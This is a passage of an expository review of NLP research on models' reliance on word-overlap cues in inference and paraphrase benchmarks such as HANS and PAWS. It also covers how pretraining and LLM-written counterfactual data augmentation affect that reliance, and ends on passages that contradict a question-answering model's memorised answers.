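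McCoy and colleagues built HANS to detect models that do this. They wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. In every pair, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. Some hypotheses rearrange the words, turning "The doctors visited the lawyer" into "The lawyer visited the doctors". Others copy an unbroken stretch of the premise, as when "The senator near the lawyer danced" is paired with "The lawyer danced", or a complete clause, as when "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" is paired with "The actor slept". Half of all the pairs are entailments, and neutral and contradiction both count as non-entailment, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. Crowdworkers scored 76%, with almost the same accuracy on both labels, which suggests their mistakes did not come from the cue.

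PAWS is the counterpart for paraphrase detection. Models for this task usually train on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, found that only about 1,000 QQP pairs use exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. To make harder pairs, they had a program swap words of the same grammatical type and keep the result if a language model scored it nearly as fluent as the original. For example, the program turns "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" Five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept those on which at least four agreed.

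Only 31% of the PAWS pairs built from Quora questions are paraphrases. A model that answers "paraphrase" whenever the words match therefore scores about 31%, while one that always answers "not a paraphrase" scores about 69%. A score of 40% is only about 9 points above what a model would get by relying entirely on word overlap.

### What pretraining changed

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned five encoders on MNLI and on QQP, with five runs each. One had BERT-base's design but no pretraining.

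| Accuracy in % | MNLI, ordinary test | HANS | QQP, ordinary test | PAWS (Quora) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

A larger model and more pretraining text both improved scores on HANS. BERT-large has three times as many parameters as BERT-base and scored 8.9 points higher. RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on ten times as much text as BERT-base, scored 11.6 points higher.

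The totals make these models look better than they are, because the models get nearly all of the entailments right. *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) reports the two halves of HANS separately. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base both got 98.5% of the entailments right, but only 29.3% and 48.2% of the non-entailments, respectively. In *Fighting Bias with Bias* (Reif and Schwartz, 2023), RoBERTa-large got 56.5% of the non-entailments right. Better pretraining therefore almost doubled accuracy on the examples that break the cue, but the best of these encoders still got more than four in ten of them wrong.

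On PAWS, pretraining made no consistent difference. The encoder without pretraining scored higher than BERT-base, and all the scores were within about 12 points of the score that the word-overlap cue alone would give.

### Deleting the examples that break the cue

Tu and colleagues suspected that the encoders had learned from MNLI, rather than from pretraining, that word order matters. If pretraining had taught them this, the encoders would resist the cue whatever they saw in fine-tuning. Tu and colleagues found 727 MNLI pairs, 0.2% of the dataset, that resemble HANS's cue-breaking examples, with every hypothesis word in the premise and a label other than entailment. McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, presumably because they matched words differently.

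To test the idea, Tu and colleagues calculated the share of hypothesis words that also appeared in the premise for every neutral and contradictory pair in MNLI. They deleted increasing numbers of these pairs, starting with those that had the highest share. After each deletion, they fine-tuned the encoders on the remaining MNLI pairs and tested them on HANS. As a control, they deleted the same number of MNLI pairs at random.

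The encoders' accuracy on HANS fell as the deletions grew. With 6.4% of the training data gone, most of the pretrained encoders scored close to 50%, no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the others. Random deletions of the same size did no harm, so the loss came from which examples were missing.

Deleting 6.4% removes about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727. Most of the deleted pairs had high but incomplete overlap, and the encoders had apparently learned something from those too. The result therefore does not show that a few hundred examples were enough.

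Tu and colleagues ran a more precise experiment on QQP. They trained BERT-base on QQP together with MNLI, SNLI and HANS, which raised its PAWS score from 36.1% to 45.9%. When they deleted 228 QQP pairs that used the same words without being paraphrases, the score dropped to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% when they deleted 228 random pairs. Less than 0.1% of QQP accounted for most of the improvement. The training data still included 15,000 HANS examples that break a very similar cue for entailment, but these did not make up for the deleted QQP pairs.

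These experiments support the claim that pretraining helps a model learn from rare cue-breaking examples but does not remove the need for them. If an encoder had learned to ignore word overlap from general text alone, it would have kept its HANS score after the deletions.

### A stronger repeat and an objection

Reif and Schwartz found a similar result without specifying a cue in advance. They grouped MNLI's training pairs into ten clusters according to a fine-tuned encoder's internal representations, then removed every pair whose label was not the most common one in its cluster, which was 21% of the data. RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the non-entailments in HANS fell from 56.5% to 2.9%, compared with 55.7% after a random deletion of the same size. Its accuracy on the ordinary MNLI test fell by only about two points on average across this and two other ways of choosing what to remove.

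They also put some of the removed pairs back. Returning 20% of them recovered about half of the accuracy lost on a test of cue-breaking pairs from MNLI itself. Returning more helped much less, and accuracy had not fully recovered even with 70% returned. Two debiasing methods that reweight or filter the remaining examples recovered less than one of the 21 points that RoBERTa-large had lost. DeBERTa-large, a later encoder, lost about as much accuracy as RoBERTa-large across four datasets, so there was little sign that a better encoder depended less on these examples.

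Rajaee and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They first fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on all of MNLI, then continued on 66,000 examples that a simple word-based model had failed to learn or had learned and forgotten. The second stage raised BERT's HANS score from 63.9% to 73.8% and RoBERTa's from 73.3% to 78.9%. When they removed 6,350 non-entailment examples with at least 80% word overlap from the second stage, BERT still scored 72.3% and RoBERTa 78.4%. They inferred that examples resembling HANS are not the main reason the method works.

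This objection is weaker than it seems because the encoders had already seen all the removed examples in the first stage. The experiment shows only that they did not need to see them again. The removal also lowered accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS, from 69.7% to 60.8% for RoBERTa and from 55.9% to 51.1% for BERT. This drop is not visible in the overall scores; RoBERTa's accuracy on entailments, for example, rose to compensate. Still, the full second stage had raised each encoder's accuracy on non-entailments by more than 20 points. RoBERTa kept over half of this gain after the removal and BERT kept about four fifths, so training on other hard examples evidently also weakens the cue.

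Another of their results fits Tu and colleagues' account well. They took encoders trained on MNLI and tested them on SNLI pairs with different degrees of word overlap. RoBERTa got 92.7% of non-entailments right when overlap was at least 80% but incomplete, and 17.6% when it was complete. Non-entailments with complete overlap are much rarer in MNLI, so RoBERTa failed where it had the fewest training examples. Labelling errors in SNLI may exaggerate the drop.

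Rajaee and colleagues also found a reverse cue, in which low overlap suggests non-entailment. At overlaps below 20%, BERT got 96.7% of non-entailments right but only 55.5% of entailments. Three debiasing methods that improved HANS scores did not reduce this bias, and HANS cannot be used to test for it because all its examples have complete overlap.

### How many examples are enough

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how the number of cue-breaking examples a model needs changes with pretraining. They pretrained RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each model on classification tasks that it could solve using either a grammatical rule or a surface cue. In one task, every positive example had a main verb ending in "-ing"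 and contained the word "the". The researchers added a few examples in which only the grammatical rule gave the right label, and tested whether each model had adopted the rule or the cue.

| Pretraining text | Cue-breaking share at which the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | No complete switch, even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
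| About 30 billion words | Around 0%, with mixed results |

This is the clearest evidence that pretraining reduces the number of cue-breaking examples a model needs. Most of the models with little pretraining could already detect the grammatical features when nothing else predicted the label, but they lacked a preference for using them. The rows differ in model size as well as in the amount of text, because the researchers used smaller models for the smaller pretraining sets.

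The result in the last row goes further than Tu and colleagues' conclusion, because RoBERTa-base often relied on grammar rather than the presence of "the" even with no cue-breaking examples. But it usually relied on capital letters rather than grammar when those were the competing cue. Entailment also depends on far more than one grammatical feature, so a model may need many more examples to learn it.

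Longer fine-tuning might also help a model learn from rare examples. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, BERT-base's accuracy on the ordinary MNLI test levelled off after about three epochs (passes through the training data), but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The model's training loss on high-overlap non-entailments took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Developers who stop training when MNLI accuracy stops improving may therefore stop too early.

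Rajaee and colleagues could not confirm that longer training makes much difference. Going from three epochs to 20 raised BERT's HANS score from 63.9% to 65.8% and left RoBERTa's almost unchanged. Tu and colleagues had compared their 20-epoch BERT, which scored 62.5%, with an earlier team's score of 53.8%. Since Rajaee and colleagues got 63.9% after three epochs, much of that gap may come from differences between runs or set-ups.

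Some patterns take more examples to learn than others. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned encoders directly on about 12,000 examples from HANS or from PAWS. All of them quickly reached 100% on HANS, but on PAWS they struggled to reach 90% even with the full set. PAWS sentences average 21 words, compared with nine in HANS, and have more complex grammar. QQP also has only 247 pairs that break the cue. Either the harder pattern or the smaller number of examples could explain why pretraining did not help on PAWS.

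Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, isolated the effect of difficulty with a small network that had no pretraining. Its inputs were sequences of ten numbers, a hidden rule determined the label, and the number 2 served as the cue. When the rule was that the sequence contained a 1, the network learned it even if the cue was wrong only once for every 10,000 times it was right. When the rule was that two neighbouring numbers were equal, and the cue was wrong as often as it was right, the network stopped using the cue but usually still failed to learn the rule. When less than about 1% of the data broke the cue, extra examples sometimes only moved the network from one shortcut to another.

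### What this predicts for augmentation

Counterfactual edits add examples that break the word-overlap cue, and pretraining reduces the number of such examples a model needs. Suppose, for illustration, that a weak encoder needs 2,000 of them and a strong one needs 500. If the ordinary data already contain 700, adding 3,000 edits will help the weak encoder but not the strong one. If the ordinary data contain only 50, the edits will help both. Real models have no sharp threshold, but augmentation should still help a lot when the ordinary data contain too few of these examples for the model, and little otherwise.

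Tu and colleagues came close to testing this with combined training, though they added whole datasets from related tasks instead of edited examples. On HANS, the extra data raised BERT-base's score by 5.7 points but did not help RoBERTa-base, the better encoder, which went from 74.1% to 72.8%. On PAWS, for which the ordinary data contain fewer cue-breaking examples, the extra data raised BERT-base's score by 9.8 points and RoBERTa-base's by 9.1.

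Min and colleagues tested targeted edits by swapping subject and object in hypotheses from MNLI and pairing each original with its swapped version. For example, they paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labelled the pair a non-entailment. Adding 1,215 such pairs to MNLI raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on the HANS non-entailments that rearrange the premise's words, and left its MNLI score at 84%. With only 405 pairs, about 0.1% of the training set, BERT got every subject-object swap in HANS right, whereas McCoy and colleagues' BERT had got none right.

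The improvement extended to sentences unlike the edits, with accuracy on relative clauses, for example, rising from 33% to 83%. Min and colleagues concluded that BERT already represented the grammar it needed but had lacked examples showing that grammar mattered for the task. But accuracy on passive sentences reached only 13%, which suggests that BERT's knowledge of them was weaker to begin with. BERT also became less accurate on pairs where word overlap gives the right answer. Min and colleagues did not test a stronger encoder, so their experiment cannot show whether one would have gained less.

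The crowdworkers' edits had no such effect, since they were not aimed at word overlap and had even strengthened the cue. Joshi and He's ordinary training sets were also small. If SNLI breaks the cue as often as MNLI does, only about 15 of 8,300 pairs would have complete overlap and a label other than entailment. Tu and colleagues' account would therefore predict RoBERTa's low HANS score in Joshi and He's experiments, and edits aimed at word overlap might well have raised it.

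Stronger models can gain more from added examples than weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues added 12,000 PAWS pairs to QQP and tested six models. The gain on PAWS was 1 point for a model that mostly ignores word order, 23 for a recurrent network and 51.5 for BERT, which rose from 33.5% to 85.0% with no loss on QQP. All six started below 40%, so all had room to improve, but the simplest could not represent the difference that the examples were meant to teach. BERT's kind of pretraining was not essential, since a network with 590,000 parameters, designed to compare the words of two sentences in detail, gained 51 points without it.

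Added examples can also introduce a new cue. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI plus most of the HANS templates and tested it on the rest. It got none of the entailed passive sentences right, probably because all the passives among the added examples were non-entailments.

### Larger generative models

The encoders in these experiments have at most a few hundred million parameters. No known work from 2024 to 2026 repeats the removal experiment on a large generative model, though such work may exist. The closest results concern other tasks or cues.

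*DARWIN 1.5* (2024), a paper on a language model for materials science, includes a small pilot of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 500 examples and varied the share of artificial counterexamples from 0% to 20%. At 5% (25 examples), almost all of the targeted false answers disappeared. This resembles the encoder results, but the errors were invented facts rather than reliance on word overlap.

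*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) is less encouraging about scale. It tested models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters and varied how strongly a spurious cue correlated with facts about people. A stronger correlation made the models worse at recalling facts and less likely to identify a person as unknown, and larger models did no better. On this evidence, a tenfold increase in size does not by itself make up for data in which the cue is rarely wrong. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) also varied the share of training data that carries a cue, from 10% to 90%, but the researchers inserted the cues themselves.

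*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on work by Lovering and colleagues, who predicted a model's reliance on a feature from how easily the model can extract it after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide. The same two factors matter for encoders. Evidence may have less effect when it comes from examples in a prompt. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports that models are hard to steer on features unrelated to meaning, such as sentence length and overlap.

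Greater sensitivity to rare examples may also be a drawback. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that models exploit weaker correlations as they get stronger, so a model that can unlearn one cue from fewer examples may also pick up a new one more easily.

A removal experiment would be harder to run on a current generative model than on BERT. BERT learned entailment only from the fine-tuning data, so deleting pairs from MNLI removed its only labelled evidence against the cue. A model already trained on instructions and a large part of the web may have seen thousands of similar examples, possibly including HANS itself. Researchers would have to find and delete those too, then repeat the earlier training.

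## Counterfactuals written by language models, and the models trained on them

The crowdworkers' edits were expensive and mostly repeated a few kinds of change, which may be why they did so little for RoBERTa. A large language model can write tens of thousands of edits at a much lower cost and in more varied wording. Since 2022, several teams have trained classifiers on such edits and reported gains of several points, even for RoBERTa-large. But much of the gain on ordinary and out-of-domain tests also appears when the large model paraphrases the training data or writes new examples instead of counterfactual edits. The trained classifiers are also small, with at most about 400 million parameters.

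### How DISCO writes and filters edits

*DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) uses GPT-3 to edit premises from SNLI. It starts from ambiguous premise-hypothesis pairs, those on which a classifier's confidence fluctuates during training. A parser splits each premise into phrases, and a program blanks out one phrase at a time. GPT-3 then fills the blank to give the pair a chosen new label, while the hypothesis stays the same.

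Suppose the premise is "A man in a red coat is feeding pigeons in a park" and the hypothesis is "A man is outdoors". Replacing "in a park" with "in his kitchen" makes the hypothesis false, but no replacement for "in a red coat" is likely to. The phrase that determines the label isn't known in advance, so the program tries replacing every phrase and produces far more candidates than are needed.

A filter then removes the failures in two stages. First, simple rules discard candidates that copy from the prompt, share too many words with the hypothesis or use a negation word to flip the label. The negation rule is included because crowdworkers' habit of flipping labels this way had strengthened the negation cue. Next, a DeBERTa-v2 encoder trained for natural language inference estimates the probability of the new label before and after the edit. The filter keeps candidates for which this probability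 rises by a large amount, for example from 0.05 to 0.90. The finished dataset has 75,000 examples.

Annotators labelled 510 of these examples, and 83.1% had the intended label, compared with 82.6% of the crowdworkers' edits. GPT-3 was better than the crowdworkers at turning contradictions into entailments (92% against 82%) and worse at turning neutral pairs into contradictions (76% against 86%). Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to people's habit of adding a negation. GPT-3's wording was also less repetitive, scoring 0.23 against 0.79 on a scale where 1 means constant repetition.

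### What DISCO did for RoBERTa-large

Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters, on 100,000 SNLI pairs with and without the new data. Their seven robustness tests include a set with distracting phrases and spelling noise, pairs on which a model fails if it looks only at the hypothesis, and HANS. The out-of-domain tests are MNLI-hard, which contains MNLI pairs that are also hard to classify from the hypothesis alone, and QNLI, where a model decides whether a sentence answers a question.

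| Accuracy in % | Training examples | Mean of seven robustness tests | HANS alone | MNLI-hard | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of SNLI | 100,000 | 74.8 | 65.8 | 78.6 | 73.4 |
| Part of SNLI and human edits | 108,330 | 77.8 | 65.5 | 79.0 | 72.8 |
| Part of SNLI and DISCO | 165,418 | 79.9 | 70.1 | 80.4 | 77.7 |
| All of SNLI | 549,367 | 75.9 | 73.1 | 78.4 | 64.5 |
| All of SNLI and WANLI | 652,252 | 80.1 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 78.6 |

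DISCO raised the mean robustness score by 5.1 points and the mean out-of-domain score by 2.6. The paper reports gains of 6.5 and 2.7, but a plain average of its robustness scores gives a gain of 5.1. The human edits raised robustness by 3.0 points with an eighth as many added examples, which is a larger gain per example.

There is no size-matched baseline, but the full SNLI dataset is a harder comparison because it has more than three times as many examples as the augmented set. DISCO still scored 4.0 points higher on robustness and 2.0 higher on MNLI-hard. Huang and colleagues had found no such advantage for human edits over the same number of ordinary pairs. More varied edits therefore seem to restore some of the gain, and in a larger encoder than Huang and colleagues used.

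On HANS, however, the full SNLI dataset helped more than DISCO did. A larger ordinary dataset contains more pairs that contradict the word-overlap cue, while DISCO's filter discards edits with high overlap and probably removed some of these pairs.

Chen and colleagues also counted how often the model was right on both an original pair and its edited copy. DISCO raised this rate from 59.1% to 64.1% on the crowdworkers' pairs and from 51.1% to 60.3% on pairs that GPT-3 had edited. Some of the larger gain may come from the model's familiarity with GPT-3's style.

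GPT-3's text may be useful whether or not it forms counterfactual pairs. WANLI, in the last row of the table, is a dataset of sentence pairs that GPT-3 wrote from scratch and people labelled. It contains no counterfactual edits, yet adding it to SNLI raised robustness by 4.2 points. However, a model trained on DISCO alone averaged 79.9% on the robustness tests, compared with 72.4% for one trained on WANLI alone. DISCO had an advantage in that comparison because some of the tests, like DISCO's seed examples, come from SNLI.

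### New questions for a reading model

Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023), in *CATFOOD*, gave the language model more freedom. They used SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers a model must find in a passage. For each question, a retrieval system found a related passage, and a language model wrote a new question and answer about it. The new questions are counterfactuals only in a loose sense, because they are not minimal edits of the originals. The researchers dropped questions that the passage did not seem to answer, unless at least two of three question-answering models gave the same answer as the language model. This left 50,000 to 70,000 new questions, depending on the method.

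RoBERTa-base trained on SQuAD alone gave exactly the right answer 47.7% of the time on average across six other datasets. Adding counterfactual questions written by a language model raised this by 1.9 to 4.2 points, depending on which of six models, with 6 to 20 billion parameters, wrote them. Questions from an earlier method, which stays closer to the originals, raised it by 2.9 points. Accuracy on SQuAD itself stayed at about 85%.

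Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the gains to the variety of the generated questions, but the two are only loosely related. Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2 produced almost equally varied questions, yet one model's questions gave a gain of about 3 points and the other's about 4. LLaMA's questions were less varied than either set and also gave a gain of about 4 points. Correctness may matter as well. In samples of 50, about 20% of the earlier method's questions were faulty, compared with under 5% of those from LLaMA and Flan-UL2.

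Some of the gain may also come from what the generating model learned in pretraining. Counterfactuals from GPT-NeoxT, the best generator overall, raised accuracy on biomedical questions by 5.3 points, probably because its pretraining data included medical papers. Such a benefit has little to do with counterfactuals. The baseline was trained on SQuAD alone, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of extra data, medical knowledge and how the new questions relate to the old ones.

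### Training the writer, and mixing in ordinary data

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dually Self-Improved Counterfactual Data Augmentation Using Large Language Model*, tried to improve the edits by using the classifier that would train on them. They selected the three phrases in each premise that received the most attention from the classifier, and an open Qwen2.5 model rewrote each phrase. The classifier then scored the edits by how far they shifted its prediction towards the new label. The researchers trained the Qwen2.5 model on about 25,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring edits to make it favour the high-scoring kind, then used it to produce the final edits.

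The trained model was again RoBERTa-large. On a difficult set of 20,000 ambiguous SNLI pairs, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 58.3% to 61.4% with edits written by a 7-billion-parameter model and to 64.9% with edits from a 14-billion-parameter one. On a larger SNLI set and the two halves of MNLI, where RoBERTa-large started at about 87%, the larger model's edits added 2.1 to 2.7 points. These gains were much smaller than on the ambiguous pairs, but in all four cases the larger model's edits closed 16% to 20% of the gap to a perfect score.

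The two language models that wrote the edits supplied nearly the same number of usable ones for the ambiguous pairs, 16,012 and 16,403, so the larger model's advantage did not come from quantity. When the edits were given the same weight as the original examples instead of less, the gain from the larger model's edits on the ambiguous pairs fell from 6.6 points to 2.6. All these comparisons are with training on the original data alone, without a size-matched baseline.

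The filter makes it doubtful that this method removes cues. DISCO used a separate model to check the labels, but here the classifier being trained does the checking, and an edit is kept only if the classifier already assigns it the new label with high confidence. Suppose the classifier relies on negation as a sign of contradiction. An edit that turned a pair with a negation into an entailment would help correct this, but the classifier would probably label it a contradiction, and the filter would discard it. The tests consist of ordinary examples, so they cannot show whether this happened.

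Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, aimed the edits at known cues instead. The method ranks two-word phrases in SNLI hypotheses by the log of how often they occur with a label times the log of how much they raise that label's probability. The top phrase for contradiction is "nobody is", which occurs 1,784 times, always with that label. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini rewrites the premise so that the same hypothesis gets a different label, and the method keeps the edit only if both gpt-5-mini and Google's gemini-2.5-flash approve it. Each phrase then appears equally often with and without its usual label.

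The trained model was ELECTRA-Small, an encoder with about 14 million parameters that had already learned SNLI. It scored 89.4% on the ordinary test and got both members of a counterfactual pair right 63.5% of the time (its consistency). Further training on 14,631 seed examples and their edits raised consistency to 81.0% but lowered ordinary accuracy to 84.1%. When Román Jaimes mixed in an equal number of ordinary examples, drawn afresh for each pass through the data, consistency still reached 81.0% and ordinary accuracy fell only to 88.4%. This agrees with Joshi and He's finding that ordinary data protects a model from the harm that narrow edits can do.

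The 17.5-point gain is harder to interpret. The 468 test pairs come from the same pipeline as the training edits, and the judges in that pipeline treat anything the premise does not mention as absent from the scene. The model may have learned this convention. The edited copies are also never neutral, because the method turns neutral pairs into entailments or contradictions and swaps those two labels. A model that recognised an edited premise by its style could therefore rule out "neutral" as an answer. No baseline used ordinary pairs or paraphrases in place of the edits, so there is no way to tell how much these effects contributed.

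### The edit or the stronger writer

A classifier trained on a large model's edits gets more examples and more varied language, both of which could help even if no label changed. One control is to have a large model paraphrase the training examples and keep their labels. Two 2025 papers included this control, using a method called AugGPT.

*SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained RoBERTa-large on the original examples from Kaushik and colleagues' project and on a dataset of sexist and harmless sentences. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial OpenAI model, wrote the counterfactuals. Training used a contrastive loss that pushes each example away from its counterfactual and pulls it towards a copy with some unimportant words blanked out. People wrote the edited tests in the table below, so the model could not benefit from having learned GPT-4o-mini's style.

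| Accuracy in % | No augmentation | Paraphrases | Human edits | SALAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, four outside tests | 85.6 | 89.6 | 88.9 | 92.2 |
| Sentiment, edited reviews | 92.3 | 91.5 | 95.5 | 95.9 |
| Sexism, outside test | 81.0 | 78.8 | 83.1 | 83.4 |
| Sexism, edited sentences | 49.2 | 29.2 | 91.8 | 88.5 |
| Inference, MNLI-hard | 73.6 | 74.0 | 71.6 | 74.5 |
| Inference, edited pairs | 69.9 | 69.6 | 71.6 | 80.9 |

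On the outside sentiment tests, SALAD gained 6.5 points. Paraphrases gained 4.0, and randomly swapping, inserting and deleting words gained 4.8, so most of the improvement was possible without counterfactuals or text written by a language model.

On the edited tests, however, paraphrases did not help on any of them and lowered the score on the sexism test by 20 points, while SALAD raised that score by 39 points and the inference score by 11. A model evidently learns that a small change can reverse the label only if its training data includes examples of this.

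The training method also matters for natural language inference. When Bae and colleagues trained on the GPT edits without the contrastive loss, accuracy on MNLI-hard fell to 68.8%, almost five points lower than without augmentation. Their prompts only swapped entailments and contradictions, so the added data contained no neutral pairs, which may explain part of the drop. On the outside sentiment tests, a model trained with the edits alone scored 89.6%, the same as one trained with paraphrases.

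In *COBA*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on four trained models. GPT-4o-mini breaks each text into short statements with a subject, a predicate and an object. Five classifiers then vote on each word, which counts as decisive if most of them use it and spurious if only a minority do. GPT-4o-mini changes the statements with decisive words to fit a new label, keeps those with spurious words and writes a new text from the result. The vote would wrongly count a spurious cue as decisive if all five classifiers had learned it.

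The table gives average accuracy on the ordinary tests of SNLI, MNLI and two sentiment datasets, followed by the gains. GPT3Mix, another method in the comparison, has GPT-4o-mini write and label new examples. The GPT3Mix results cover only the sentiment datasets.

| Trained model | No augmentation, in % | Gain from paraphrases | Gain from CoBA | GPT3Mix gain, sentiment only | CoBA gain, sentiment only |
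|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 88.2 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| T5-base | 89.0 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| DeBERTaV3-base | 89.2 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| ModernBERT | 91.5 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

CoBA's gain shrank as the starting score rose, from 4.7 points for BERT to 2.8 for ModernBERT, an encoder from 2024. Paraphrases provided between 46% and 67% of the gain. CoBA added 1.5, 2.4, 2.0 and 1.3 points beyond paraphrases, in the order of the table, which is not a steady decline. On sentiment, however, new examples labeled by GPT-4o-mini helped ModernBERT as much as the counterfactuals did, while they helped BERT only about half as much as the counterfactuals did. This is only a hint that the best of the four models needed good additional data but not counterfactuals in particular, because it comes from two datasets with scores above 96%, where there is little room for a difference.

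Some of Jin and colleagues' scores are also hard to reconcile with other experiments. CoBA raised BERT-base from 82.4% to 91.1% on MNLI, above the 89.1% that Tu and colleagues got from the much larger RoBERTa-large. On the crowdworkers' edited film reviews, Jin and colleagues' BERT scored 52.3% without augmentation, while Kaushik and colleagues' BERT scored 82.2% after training on far fewer reviews. Comparisons within the table are probably more reliable than the size of any single gain.

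Of the other experiments, only DISCO's comparison with WANLI comes close to controlling for the writer. The question-answering experiments and the tests of Zhang and colleagues' and Román Jaimes's methods have no comparable control.

### Whether the labels really flip

All these methods depend on edits that change the correct label, and large models often fail to make them. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) reports that methods which generate an edit in a single pass often do not change the label reliably. For *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 90 people labelled edits by five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one set of film reviews edited by Llama3-70B, the label had changed in 86% of cases according to the model itself, but in only 42% according to people. Even the judge models that agreed best with people differed from them by 23 percentage points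 on average.

They then trained BERT on 500 examples, with and without edited copies, using labels from different judge models. BERT identified the topic of 76.6% of ordinary news articles correctly without the edited copies, and between 77.4% and 88.1% with them. On edited news articles that people had labelled, it got 30.7% right without the edited copies, and every augmented version did worse. This is the reverse of the pattern in *SALAD*. The gain on ordinary articles may only reflect a larger training set, since the original one was so small, and the edits did not teach BERT to follow a change of topic. The edited test set had only 45 articles per writer.

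### Which models these studies trained

| Study | Writer of the new text | Trained model | Baseline | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3 | RoBERTa-large, 355 million parameters | 100,000 ordinary pairs | 5.1 on robustness, 2.6 out of domain |
| Sachdeva and colleagues | Six models, 6 to 20 billion | RoBERTa-base, 125 million | SQuAD alone | 1.9 to 4.2 out of domain |
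| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | RoBERTa-large, 355 million | Original data alone | 2.1 to 6.6 on ordinary tests |
| Bae and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | RoBERTa-large, 355 million | Original data; paraphrases | 6.5 on outside sentiment tests, 0.9 on MNLI-hard |
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | BERT-base, T5-base, DeBERTaV3-base, ModernBERT | Original data; paraphrases; new examples | 2.8 to 4.7 on ordinary tests |
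| Román Jaimes | gpt-5-mini | ELECTRA-Small, 14 million | Same model before further training | 17.5 on counterfactual pairs, −1.0 on the ordinary test |
| Wang and colleagues | Five models, 7 to 70 billion | BERT | The same 500 examples | −4.3 to 11.5 on ordinary tests |

All seven studies trained small models. The models that wrote the counterfactuals, where their size is public, were at least 18 times as large as the models trained on them. Much of the recent evidence in favour of counterfactual augmentation therefore comes from training models far weaker in general ability than those that wrote the edits, and it gives little indication of whether a large model would gain from edits by a model like itself. *Macro*, the multilingual experiment with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma3, is an exception, and its average gains were well under a point.

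The trained models were not always weaker at the task than the models that wrote the counterfactuals. In *Truth or Twist?*, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base scored 94.7% on news topics, while the best of the five models that wrote counterfactuals scored 83.1% when prompted without fine-tuning. On SNLI, RoBERTa was ahead by half a point. A small classifier may therefore benefit more from a large model's varied language and wider knowledge than from its correct answers. A large model already has much of that language and knowledge from its own pretraining, so it may gain less from the counterfactuals, though none of the seven studies tested this.

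These doubts matter less to a developer who needs a small classifier, because any gain is useful whatever its source. A model with a few hundred million parameters costs little to run on millions of messages, responds quickly and, as the news example shows, can beat a prompted model hundreds of times its size. The choice between counterfactuals and other text from the same writer depends on what the classifier will be used on. For ordinary film reviews, paraphrases or random word changes may give most of the benefit. A moderation system that has to tell a sexist sentence from a harmless one with nearly the same words needs counterfactuals, since paraphrases made RoBERTa-large much worse at this task.

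## Passages that contradict what the model remembers

The cues in the earlier experiments came from the habits of the people who wrote the training examples, and better pretraining often weakened a model's reliance on them. In question answering, one cue comes from pretraining itself. A model meant to answer from a supplied passage may instead give the answer it remembers, and larger models remember more. Training on passages that contradict those memories produced similar relative gains in models from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, and there was a very large effect at 540 billion in a different experiment. These results are the main evidence against a general decline in the benefit of counterfactual augmentation as models grow.

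The problem matters wherever software looks up documents and passes them to a model. A shop might supply this month's price list to a model that learned last year's prices in training.

### How an altered passage works as a counterfactual

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, wrote a program that changes the answer inside a passage. One question asks whom the United States fought in World War I, and the passage states that it declared war on Germany in 1917. The program replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan" throughout, making Taiwan the correct answer according to the passage. A fine-tuned T5 model still answered "Germany".

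This is a label-flipping edit, because the replaced name determines the answer. In ordinary training data, the passage usually agrees with what the model remembers, so the model can get the right answer from either. The altered passage is a cue-breaking example because the question is the same but the remembered answer is now wrong.

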